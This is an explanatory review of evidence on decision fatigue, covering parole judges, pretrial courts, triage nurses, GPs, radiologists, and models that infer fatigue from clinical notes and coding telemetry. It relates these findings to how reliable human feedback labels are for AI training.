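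| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The later a case comes in a session, the less time usually remains, so the share of favourable rulings drops towards zero.

The same rule also produces the jump in favourable rulings after the break. The judge postpones the case that would run past the end of the hour, and a long case is more likely to do so than a short one. Favourable cases are 36% of the total but take up about 44% of the judge's time, so about 44% of postponed cases are favourable. Each postponed case opens the next session, so about 44% of sessions after a break begin with a favourable ruling, close to the 45% at which Glöckner's simulated sessions begin.

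In the simulation, every prisoner gets the ruling the case deserves, no matter how late the judge hears it. The curve reflects only when the judge hears each kind of case.

Glöckner argues that judges wouldn't need to know much about upcoming cases to estimate roughly how long they would take. The kind of request or the amount of material might indicate this, and court staff might give hints. But this is a fairly strong assumption, so Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight who stops once a case has run past the limit. In that simulation, the downward curve disappeared.

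The decline in favourable rulings reappeared, in a weaker form, when Glöckner copied one detail of the original analysis. Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph because few sessions lasted that long. Favourable rulings tend to take longer, so a case that runs past the time limit is more likely to be favourable, and dropping cases from the end removes too many favourable rulings. Combined with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, this produced a fall of about 15 percentage points, even though the simulated judges neither tired nor planned ahead.

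Glöckner estimates that time management and the dropped cases could together account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, or roughly a quarter to two-thirds of what Danziger and colleagues observed. These two factors don't explain why prisoners did so well at the start of the day, since a judge is unlikely to hold a case over from the previous afternoon.

The upper figure may be too high. It comes from a simulation in which case lengths had a standard deviation of two minutes around their averages, while the real standard deviation was about five. Glöckner also tried a wider, skewed spread and reports a similar downward pattern. But under those settings, some favourable cases are short enough to fit into almost any gap, and the favourable share of the cases that fit never falls below about 25%. Time management would then explain a fall from about 44% to 25%, and any simulated figures near zero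 would come from the small number of very late cases.

Glöckner couldn't check any of this against the rulings themselves. Danziger and colleagues were willing to share their data, but the people who had given them access didn't allow it.

### New rulings from the same setting

Two of the original researchers have since returned to the Israeli files. For the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 2,360 cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They excluded postponed decisions, agreements between lawyers and prosecutors, and other cases that weren't new parole requests or lacked usable records, which left 804 rulings.

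The pattern appeared again at about half the size. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% at the end. By the conversion above, that is a $d$ of about 0.7, still much larger than the laboratory effects. After controls, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases. Meier and colleagues suggest that the original effect may have been larger partly because that study dropped cases from the end of each session, a practice Glöckner criticised.

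They also tested the two main objections. Of the 12 characteristics they checked, 11 were balanced between early and late cases. The exception was legal representation, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said. Lawyers were present 17 percentage points more often in the first three cases of a session. Having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole, so the difference in representation would account for only about 3 points of the fall. The fall also appeared among represented and unrepresented prisoners separately.

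If Glöckner's account were right, long cases should cluster at the start of sessions, but Meier and colleagues found no such tendency. The fall was about the same size when they removed the last five minutes of each session. It shrank but didn't disappear when they removed either the first three or the last three cases. Time management may therefore have some effect at the start and end of a session, but it doesn't look like the main cause in these data.

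There is still reason to suspect that the late cases were different. The paper mainly tested whether parole makes people less likely to return to prison, and it treated the order of cases as random. Prisoners who appeared later got parole less often and also returned to prison more often, by about one percentage point per position. If the order was random, parole must explain the difference in returns, and the estimate implies that parole lowered the chance of returning by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose parole depended on their place in the order. This is a very large effect, given that 42% of the whole sample returned. A more mundane possibility is that later prisoners were riskier in ways the files don't record, which would lower their chance of parole and raise their chance of returning.

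That suspicion is unproven. The estimate is imprecise enough that an effect as small as 13 points would also fit the data. Meier and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole fall in parole. But explanations of the case order have changed. In 2011 the researchers wrote that it depended on when lawyers arrived. In the new data only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer, and officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order at random.

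Even if a case's position affects the ruling, depletion may not be the reason. Meier and colleagues describe two relevant studies. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) reproduced the main pattern in the original data but concluded that it didn't fully fit a formal version of the theory that tired judges fall back on the status quo. Plonsky and colleagues (2019) found that asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, whereas fatigue that pushes judges towards refusal should make them less likely to grant it to later ones.

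### Judges in the United States

The largest of these studies, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), examined 96,318 arraignments, the first hearings after an arrest, in a big American city from 2010 to 2015. The 41 judges decided whether to release each defendant without conditions or impose a restriction, usually bail. Few defendants could pay bail immediately, so most of those required to pay it were jailed.

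This court avoids some of the problems in the parole data. Meal breaks had fixed times, so judges had less control over which case came before a break. Defendants generally appeared in the order they were arrested, although the time of arrest isn't random.

In the raw figures, judges seem to become harsher as they work. The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., and by almost 10 points at the start of the evening shift. But the share of felonies, the type of lawyer and the balance between the two courtrooms also varied with the hour. After Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these and other differences, the release rate fell by about 6 points both between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. and between 6 p.m. and dinner at 9:15. It didn't fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

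A meal did not restore leniency either. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before it (95% confidence interval −2 to 3). This is probably the cleanest comparison in any of the court studies, because chance largely decides whether a case comes up at 12:50 or 2:20. A rebound like the one in the parole study would have been obvious. The result for dinner was similar but is less reliable, since some judges seem to have worked through the break.

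Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered whether a tired judge might go along with the prosecutor. In the 39,157 cases where the prosecutor's request was recorded, judges agreed with it about as often late in a session as early.

Unrecorded differences between cases could be hiding some fatigue, and we don't know how demanding these short hearings were. The remaining 6-point declines might reflect fatigue or case differences that the adjustment missed. Either way, who the judge was (trait) mattered more than when the judge decided (state). Among cases with identical recorded characteristics, release rates varied between judges with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

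Studies of smaller courts have had mixed results. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, studied all the traffic cases heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. At arraignment, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a court session than at the beginning, but there was no such pattern at trial. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that fatigue matters in some settings and not in others. That may be right, but a change in the kind of case over the session could also explain this difference. Shroff and Vamvourellis cite a study by Torres and Williams (2022) of 284 bail decisions in New Jersey, in which fatigue seemed to affect the amount of bail but not how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation.

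Together, the court studies make a small effect of time or position plausible, but a fall to nearly zero is very doubtful. Few of them can show whether fatigue is the cause. Medical studies offer better-controlled evidence, including a preregistered test among nurses.

### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

The parole study is also cited in debates about AI in law. When critics warn that software for assessing defendants may be biased, its supporters often answer that human judges are biased too, and that a ruling can depend on whether the judge has eaten lunch. Chatziathanasiou found this reply in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, and objects to it on two grounds.

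If late cases did worse because those prisoners had no lawyers, blaming the time of day misidentifies the problem, and handing parole decisions to an algorithm would bring new risks without fixing it. Blaming the time of day also makes courts look worse than they are, which weakens the public trust they depend on. Chatziathanasiou notes that far-right populists in Germany have already used the parole study to call for less funding for judges and harsher sentences.

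Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner's simulation explains only part of the fall, and the newer Israeli data also show a smaller fall. But the objection to changing a country's parole system because of the effect doesn't depend on that conclusion, since a contested result of uncertain size is a poor basis for such a change.

The parole study also does not prove that tired raters corrupt reward models. Even if its findings hold, they concern experts who choose between a demanding option and an easy default. A rater who compares two answers often has no such default, so the direction of any fatigue effect would be harder to predict.

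### What a timestamp can stand for

The problem of case order carries over best from courts to feedback logs. The time of a label may seem to measure the rater's condition when it mostly reflects which items came up at that time.

Suppose programmers review code changes written by an AI model. They take about seven minutes to approve a change, because they test it first, and five to reject one with an obvious fault. Like Glöckner's judge, they avoid starting a long review just before lunch. The approval rate will fall through the morning and jump after lunch, even though the time of day didn't affect how they judged any change.

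How a developer should treat late rejections depends on their cause. If the reviewers are tired, the late rejections are partly mistakes, and a model trained on them will learn those mistakes. If the reviewers are only managing their time, the rejections are sound, and giving them less weight wastes good data. Changes in the mix of items can also hide fatigue. If easier items arrive late in the day, accuracy might hold steady while the reviewers get worse.

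Shuffling the items doesn't solve this by itself. In Glöckner's simulation, the cases arrived in random order, and the curve appeared because the judge could postpone them. A useful log would therefore also record which items a rater saw and postponed, and whether the rater or a timetable set the breaks. Cutting off the ends of sessions to clean the data can also mislead, since in the simulation this alone turned a flat line into a decline.

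This also limits what we can conclude when a model predicts labels better with a timestamp than without one. In the city court that Shroff and Vamvourellis studied, the hour would have helped a model predict releases at the start of a shift, mainly because the charges, lawyers and courtroom varied with the hour. A timestamp could therefore improve a model's predictions without indicating whether the judge was tired.

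## Does decision fatigue appear in better-controlled studies of medical staff?

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions changes or worsens later ones. A fair test would compare tired and rested people who handle the same mix of cases at the same time of day. Courts rarely meet these conditions, but Sweden's medical advice line, 1177, nearly does. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) used its call records to test the hypothesis in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*.

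### How overlapping shifts separate fatigue from case mix

Specialist nurses answer the line and rate how soon each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". A typical shift lasts six to eight hours and includes about 21 calls, a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks. When a nurse is free, the computer puts through the next caller in the queue. Nurses don't know who is calling or why before they answer, so they can't put off long cases until after lunch.

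Morning and afternoon shifts overlap between about 1 and 5 p.m. During the overlap, nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had been at work for about 35 minutes and had taken four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, and the same staff rotate between the two shifts. If more people with chest pain call at 3 p.m., they reach tired and rested nurses alike.

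The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, using only busy stretches with at least five calls on each side. This comparison is less reliable because the log shows gaps between calls, some of which may have been paperwork rather than breaks.

Andersson and colleagues reasoned that tired people gather less information and lean more on what they already expect. They made two predictions:

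1. Tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, meaning the rating that the same nurse most often gives to that type of complaint.
2. Tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a doubtful case to be seen is safe and saves further questions.

The study was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. The plan set out the predictions, the rules for excluding calls, and the results that would count for or against fatigue. The researchers had developed these using 203,100 earlier judgments from the same service, which they kept out of the final test.

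Fixing the analysis plan limits analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among many reasonable ways of analysing the same data. A researcher can measure fatigue by time of day, number of cases or time since a break, and can look for its effects in dozens of outcomes. With enough combinations, some will show a pattern by chance.

### What a Bayes factor of 22 means

The new sample had 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but each test could use only calls from the overlap or from busy stretches around breaks, which were a small part of the sample.

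| Comparison | Outcome | Calls tested | Effect of fatigue (95% credible interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift vs afternoon shift | Personal default | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Morning shift vs afternoon shift | Urgency | 9,648 | *d* = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before vs after a break | Personal default | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
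| Before vs after a break | Urgency | 3,794 | *d* = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

An odds ratio of 1 or a *d* of 0 means no difference. Neither prediction came true, and the estimates around breaks were slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

$$\text{Bayes factor for no effect} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect in the predicted direction})}$$

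A value of 22 means that the data were 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has one. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance of no effect at about 96%.

The Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis predicts. The stated prior for the effect was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, on an urgency scale from 0 to 4. Under this prior, any increase has a more than two-thirds chance of being larger than the entire scale. Predicting such impossible results puts the fatigue hypothesis at a disadvantage against the hypothesis of no effect. Andersson and colleagues had used a much narrower prior when planning the study. By a rough calculation, applying that prior to the final estimates would cut the lowest Bayes factor from 22 to about 3, which is weak evidence. The other three would be about 9 or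 higher, so the overall result would still favour no effect.

The credible intervals depend much less on the prior and are easier to interpret. Two of the four researchers, Persson and Tinghög, had earlier reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only 20% of the last. The team designed the new study to detect an effect half that size, a *d* of 0.20. All four intervals exclude an effect that large, but not a smaller one. The best estimate for the overlap is that tired nurses rated calls 0.07 points higher, as if they had moved one call in 14 up by one level.

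### How the same calls could have shown fatigue

Changes in why people call at different times of day could produce a pattern in these calls that looks like decision fatigue. The share of calls rated "immediately" rose from 14.8% at about 8 a.m. to 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues show in their supplement that different complaints come in at different hours, and a shift from sore throats towards chest pain would raise the ratings whether or not the nurses were tired. Closing hours at ordinary clinics could have a similar effect.

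A researcher could explain shorter calls afterwards by saying that tired nurses ask fewer questions, or longer calls by saying that they think more slowly. Tired nurses in the overlap had calls about 15 seconds shorter than rested ones, while calls before a break were about 16 seconds longer than calls after it. The Bayes factors favoured a real difference both times. According to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2025), the first draft of the plan predicted both. After the reviewers objected, the researchers made call length an exploratory measure that couldn't count for or against fatigue.

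One of those reviewers, Julia Allan, had led the most similar study with the opposite result. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) was an observational study of about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's medical helpline. It concluded that nurses' decisions became more conservative with every call since their last break. Only 3,794 calls qualified for the Swedish study's comparison of urgency around breaks, so sample size doesn't settle which study is right. The Swedish study has one advantage, which is that the researchers couldn't adjust the analysis after seeing the results.

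Allan praised the Swedish study but didn't think case mix could explain everything in the wider literature. In the peer review file, Allan points out that hospital staff wash their hands less as a shift goes on, even though the task is the same each time. That's a reasonable objection, although skipping a routine chore is different from misjudging a case.

### Doctors who see different patients later in the day

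Most medical studies of decision fatigue use appointment times or the order of patients. In an influential study, Linder and colleagues (2014) found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription is quicker than persuading a patient to go without one.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, using 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian general practitioners (GPs). They predicted that GPs would prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that take effort to bring up. Over 15 consultations, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 22% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. The antibiotic effect is small and would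 raise a 10% prescribing rate to about 10.8%.

Fatigue would explain why GPs prescribe more antibiotics and fewer preventive drugs in later appointments, but so could the way appointments are booked. People who need a routine check for a long-term condition can book ahead, while someone with a new infection may take whatever slot is left that day. If the booked patients tend to come earlier, antibiotic prescribing will rise and preventive prescribing will fall even if the GP never tires. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other characteristics, but their data didn't show which visits were booked in advance.

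Maier and colleagues did more than most to guard against chance findings, by repeating the analysis on consultations from 2000 to 2003. The results for antibiotics, statins and osteoporosis drugs held up, but this check can't rule out a booking pattern that existed in both periods. Two of the five predictions also failed. Opioid prescriptions didn't change, and prescriptions for benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, fell slightly in the main sample instead of rising. Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules stop these drugs from being the easy option, which may be true, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

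*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset, about two million consultations with 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. From the 8 a.m. hour to the 4 p.m. hour, the share of visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Exemptions from particular duties fell through the morning, recovered after lunch and fell again, much like the rulings in the parole study.

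Antibiotics for respiratory infections and spinal X-rays for back pain showed no consistent trend. Gutman and colleagues had chosen these two outcomes because earlier work suggested that fatigue affects them. They are also the only two that compare patients with the same diagnosis, so changes in which patients come in should affect them least. For the other outcomes, the database recorded neither how ill the patients were nor how busy the doctors were at each hour. The researchers adjusted for each doctor's usual habits, but that would not remove the bias if soldiers who feel too ill to work tend to come first thing in the morning.

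Their interpretation could also have explained the opposite result. They treat refusing sick leave as the easy choice for a tired military doctor, because it suits the army. If tired doctors had granted more sick leave instead, they could have said that tired doctors give patients what they ask for, which is the standard explanation for why tired doctors prescribe more antibiotics.

Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for fatigue that builds up over days. They followed 43 hospital doctors through 1,306 working days and counted days with at least one of five events, such as dangerously low blood sugar or two drugs that work against each other. The number of days worked in a row made no clear difference, but each extra patient raised the odds of an event that day by 10.7%.

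Kruer and colleagues take this as a warning about heavy workloads, but more patients also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Events occurred on about 23% of days, and the median load was 13 patients. If every patient carried the same fixed risk, going from 13 patients to 14 would raise the odds of an event by about 9%, close to the increase they found. So the result doesn't show that busy doctors make worse decisions about each patient. The team described the study as exploratory and chose the five events itself through discussion. The hospitals assigned patients by unit and team, so there is little reason to expect that patients differed between a doctor's first and seventh day, but the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest difference between days.

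### Mammograms and a moving threshold

Reading mammograms is closer to annotation because an expert looks at one item after another and labels each. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared 197 radiologists who had read test sets at different times of day. Each radiologist read 60 mammograms, 40 of them normal, at workshops held during annual conferences, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020). The results were notable for specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears.

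| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 a.m. | 82.7% |
| 10 a.m. to noon | 71.7% |
| 2 to 4 p.m. | 81.4% |
| 4 to 6 p.m. | 74.0% |

The gap between early and late morning is four to five extra false alarms per 40 normal cases. Test sets control case mix far better than clinic records do. However, different radiologists read at different times, and nobody assigned the times at random. The researchers adjusted for experience and specialist training, but people who choose an 8 a.m. session at a conference may differ in other ways. Of the three performance measures the researchers tested, only specificity varied clearly. They did not attribute the differences to fatigue, since a short workshop is very different from a working day.

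Much larger studies of real screening found the opposite pattern. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from a trial with more than a million women in England and 360 expert readers. Readers recalled 4.66% of women for more tests at the start of a session, but only 3.24% by the 200th woman. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, but kept finding cancers at the same rate. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in one half of the trial they worked in opposite orders. Recalls still fell for both, so the mix of cases doesn't explain the drop.

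Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers' ability to recognise cancer stayed the same while their threshold for recalling a woman rose. A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed this rise. In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*) also found fewer false alarms later in a batch, after adjusting for time of day, but readers detected slightly fewer cancers too.

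A rater's state can matter even when it doesn't make the rater worse. The English readers were probably most accurate late in a session, so excluding late labels to avoid fatigue would have removed the better ones. Yet the same borderline mammogram could get a different label at position 5 than at position 150.

### What the null result leaves open

People can be tired without deciding differently. In *Take a break*, a study of two-hour mammogram sessions, readers who had a break felt less tired and showed less fatigue in their blinking, but they weren't significantly more accurate. So the Swedish result doesn't show whether the nurses felt tired, which nobody measured, or whether fatigue is detectable in what medical staff write, as it seems to be in physicians' notes.

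It also provides little evidence about whether the nurses' ratings were right. If a tired nurse rates one caller's urgency too high and another's too low, the errors can cancel out in the average. The test of personal defaults would detect a nurse who falls back on habit, but not one who makes more scattered mistakes. Checking the ratings' accuracy would require knowing what happened to the callers afterwards.

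Sleep loss could still have an effect, because the main comparison took place in the afternoon and did not test it. The evidence from night work is mixed. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen reports no significant overall rise in errors on evening or night shifts, although doctors in training made more errors at night. Very long sessions without breaks are also untested, because the Swedish nurses had lunch and other breaks during their 6.5 hours.

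Decision fatigue may affect inexperienced people more than experts with settled routines. AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* describes a study in which junior radiologists seemed to compensate for tiredness late in the day by recalling more women, many of them unnecessarily. The Swedish nurses were specialists, and software guided them through each caller's symptoms. The software alone probably doesn't explain why the Swedish and Scottish results differ, because Allan notes that nurses in the comparable British service also use software.

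Like people paid to compare AI outputs, the nurses handle a steady stream of unrelated cases, spend a few minutes on each and give a rating on a short scale. But a nurse can't easily skim a live conversation, whereas a rater can skim two long answers. Many raters also lack the nurses' training, guidance software and regular breaks. The Swedish study is therefore a good reason not to assume that every afternoon label is worse, but it is weak evidence that raters are immune to decision fatigue.

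Labelling companies could run the same test on their own records. They would need staggered shifts and a shared queue that hands out items at random, so that people starting a shift and people finishing one label the same mix of items during the same hour.

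## Can a model tell a rater's state from text, clicks and timestamps?

A tired person may make much the same decisions as a rested one and still write about them differently. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, looked for such differences in notes from 129,228 emergency department visits at one American hospital between 2010 and 2012. They trained a model to identify doctors who had worked a lot in the past week, using only the text of their notes, and it did somewhat better than chance.

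### Finding overworked doctors from their notes

Sixty doctors wrote the notes over 11,592 shifts. Hsu and colleagues compared doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days, including the current one, with doctors on their first shift in a week. They used the number of days worked as a proxy for tiredness, which they didn't measure directly.

Notes could also differ because overworked doctors see different patients. The researchers found no clear difference in patients' age, sex or race. Of 154 reasons for coming to hospital, 10 differed between the groups by the usual statistical threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance. The researchers also balanced the groups by reason for visit, and a model given only that reason did no better than guessing.

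The main model used simple measures of each note, such as its length, its readability and the share of various kinds of words, along with how predictable the wording was to GPT-2, an early language model that the team had trained further on the hospital's notes. After a heavy week, doctors' wording was more predictable, with less use of "I", "think" and "believe" and more use of words of certainty such as "clear" and "never". These signals were all weak. The strongest, predictability, had a correlation of about 0.09 with workload, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

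The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 60.1%. This is the chance that, given one random note from each group, the model scores the overworked doctor's note higher. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model 100%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, we can convert the AUC into an effect size $d$:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.601) \approx 0.36$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. A gap of this size is detectable across thousands of notes but nearly useless for judging a single note. The model classified 57% of the test notes correctly. Suppose it is equally accurate on both groups, and 15% of the notes in a new batch come from overworked doctors. It would flag about 45% of the batch, and only about 19% of the flagged notes would come from overworked doctors.

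Hsu and colleagues also asked Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, which of two notes came from the more tired doctor. Its AUC was 53.5%. Current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to what they could detect.

### Tired doctors or particular doctors?

An AUC of 60% could arise even if tiredness had no effect on the notes. The researchers put all of each patient's notes in either the training or the test data, but the same 60 doctors appear in both. Suppose that full-time doctors have a recognisable style, and that they wrote 60% of the notes in the high-workload group and 40% of those in the other. A model that recognised only full-time doctors would then have an AUC of exactly 60%, but it would be detecting a trait of the doctors rather than tiredness.

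A further analysis makes it unlikely that the score reflects only stable differences between doctors. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor wrote each note, the score still rose with the number of days worked, but the link was weak. Scores of 0 and 1, the two extremes, should separate a first shift from a fifth or later one, a difference of at least four days. After adjustments for the doctor, date and patient, moving from 0 to 1 went with a difference of only 0.4 days. Part of the shortfall arises because this analysis included doctors with middling workloads. The rest suggests that the score reflects a good deal besides recent work.

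Hsu and colleagues also checked the score against other likely causes of fatigue that were not used to train the model. The score was higher on overnight shifts, after irregular starting times, and when the doctor had already seen more patients that day. These links are statistically clear and are the best evidence that the model learned something general, but they are small. Notes from the overnight shift scored about half a point higher on a scale of 0 to 100. A doctor who has seen many patients may also write formulaic notes because of a backlog, in which case the score would reflect time pressure rather than fatigue.

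Patients' ethnicity made more difference to the score than the night shift did. Scores were about 1.2 points higher for notes about Black patients and 2 points higher for notes about Hispanic patients than for notes about White patients, although their doctors had worked just as many days. Hsu and colleagues suggest that doctors may be less engaged with these patients, which would be a serious inequality in care but not tiredness from overwork. The notes could also differ because the cases do. Whatever the reason, anyone who used this score to discard "tired" notes would discard a larger share of the notes about Black and Hispanic patients.

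### Why days worked and predicted fatigue gave different answers

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. The tests are expensive and some are invasive, so if very few come back positive, doctors are probably testing the wrong people. Among 1,017 tested patients, each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue was associated with an 18% lower share of positive tests, for example 8.2% instead of 10%. The number of days the doctor had worked made no clear difference. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?* gives the drop as 19% in the version later published in *Nature Communications*.

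Hsu and colleagues see this contrast as a strength of their method. Days worked is a crude measure, since someone can sleep badly after a week off, whereas a note might reflect how tired the doctor was with that particular patient. Their argument treats a note as a sum:

$$W = Y + \Delta + X$$

A model trained to detect a writer's recent workload from patient notes will also pick up everything else that affects tiredness, because both affect the writing in the same way. Its apparent errors about workload may therefore be correct readings of tiredness.

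The weak point is $X$. Hsu and colleagues drop it from the predictions because patients don't differ with workload, and their formal proof omits it from the start. But if the patient affects the same features of the note, such as how predictable it is, a model given only the total can't remove the patient's part, so its score will also contain some of $X$.

Lower yield could then be unrelated to tiredness. A patient with vague chest pain and no risk factors may get a standard note even from a rested doctor, and is also less likely to be having a heart attack. The researchers adjusted for the reason for the visit, but "chest pain" includes both pulled muscles and blocked arteries.

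Days worked avoids this problem, because a patient's condition can't change how many shifts the doctor has already done, so it is the fairer test of fatigue. The estimate is imprecise, though. Compared with doctors on their first day, doctors on their fifth could have a share of positive tests anywhere between about 10 percentage points lower and 5 points higher, by the reported margin of error. The 18% figure is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 35%.

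### Why machine-written notes scored as tired

The researchers then had their version of GPT-2 write the history of the patient's present illness in 1,471 notes and scored the results with the same fatigue model.

| Who wrote the text | Unpredictability to GPT-2 (log perplexity) | Predicted fatigue, compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.61 | −66% |
| GPT-2, with some randomness | 1.33 | +8% |
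| GPT-2, always choosing the likeliest word | 0.60 | +189% |

Hsu and colleagues report that machine-written notes scored higher than doctors' notes, by 17% in the abstract and 74% in the main text. The University of Chicago repeats the 74% figure for the published version. That figure is the difference between +8% and −66%, so it doesn't mean that the machine's scores were 1.74 times the doctors'. The percentages are probably hundredths of a standard deviation. They can't be percentages of the average score, because that average is around 0.5 and a value 189% above it would be off the scale.

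GPT-2's notes were almost certain to get high fatigue scores. GPT-2 writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, and the fatigue model relies most heavily on the probability that the same GPT-2 assigns to the words in a note. The more strictly GPT-2 was restricted to its most probable words, the higher its notes scored. The result would probably have been similar if rested doctors had written every note in the training data, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 learned signs of fatigue from the doctors.

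Researchers could test for that by training one language model on notes from first shifts and another on notes from the end of heavy weeks, then comparing their output using a measure that doesn't come from either model. This is the most important experiment for correction models. Whatever its result, Hsu and colleagues' warning still applies that formulaic notes may leave out details a doctor needs, whether a person or a model wrote them.

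### Habits, hours and accepted code

Programmers who accept or reject code suggestions leave a simpler record, often just a click, a time and a user ID. In a regression by Ziegler and colleagues, Copilot users' habits mattered more than the time of day.

The largest difference was between people. Users whose coding was most concentrated in working hours had an acceptance rate about 3.6 percentage points lower than those whose coding was least concentrated there. After accounting for this, the rate differed by 0.1 points between working hours and other times, which could easily be chance. The rate was up to 1.9 points higher when people coded at their usual time.

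The first of these is a trait, or at least a lasting difference in the kind of work people do. The last is harder to classify, because someone who normally stops at five and is still coding at eleven may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline, which is a state. They may also be fixing an urgent fault in unfamiliar code, where the suggestions really are worse. Knowing the time and the user ID would improve a model's predictions in either case.

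### Predicting the verdict without seeing the suggestion

Jiang and colleagues built a small neural network that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion, using twelve inputs, none of which describes the code the developer is about to judge. Eleven describe the past week's activity for the developer or the project, such as the share of suggestions accepted and their average length. The twelfth is the version of the editing software.

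The predictor was right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Its accuracy on the original mix was 97.3%, which is less impressive because developers rejected about 90% of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time.

If the 92% figure is correct, we can predict most verdicts without looking at what people are judging. But a figure this high could also be a sign of leakage, where information about the answer gets into a model's inputs. Jiang and colleagues split the data soundly, training on the first 80% of the records and testing on the last 20%, so the model didn't train on later verdicts. However, they chose the twelve inputs using all the records, including the test period, which probably inflates the result a little.

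The weekly histories are a bigger worry because Jiang and colleagues don't specify that each history stops before the suggestion being predicted. If it doesn't, the inputs contain part of the answer. If a developer saw only one suggestion that week, the share accepted would be 0% or 100%, which would reveal the verdict. The leak would hardly matter for a developer who saw hundreds of suggestions a week.

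Leakage through the developer's history can't explain all of the accuracy, which was still 85.3% without any of those inputs. The project's history might leak in the same way, but accuracy was 90.9% without it. Removing the software version, the most important single input, cut accuracy to 82.6%, and a version number can't contain the verdict.

Little of this looks like rater state. The same developers appear in training and test data, and an average over a week mostly describes someone's habits and current project. The version number tracks changes in the AI model, but it may also mark teams that are slow to update. The researchers had already dropped workday and time of day, the inputs most likely to track tiredness. A test for rater state would compare a developer's past hour with their usual behaviour, then check whether the pattern holds for developers who were not in the training data.

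### Typing as a sign of state

Signals from the last minute come closer to this. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, predicted whether users would accept code suggestions from their typing speed, pauses, corrections, movement between files and record of accepting suggestions. The model did not use the text of the code and had an AUC of 72.6%.

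Recent acceptances were again the strongest predictor, followed by typing rhythm. People typing quickly and steadily accepted fewer suggestions than those typing slowly or in bursts. Al Awad and colleagues interpret fast typing as deep concentration, but it could equally mean that the programmer already knew what to write.

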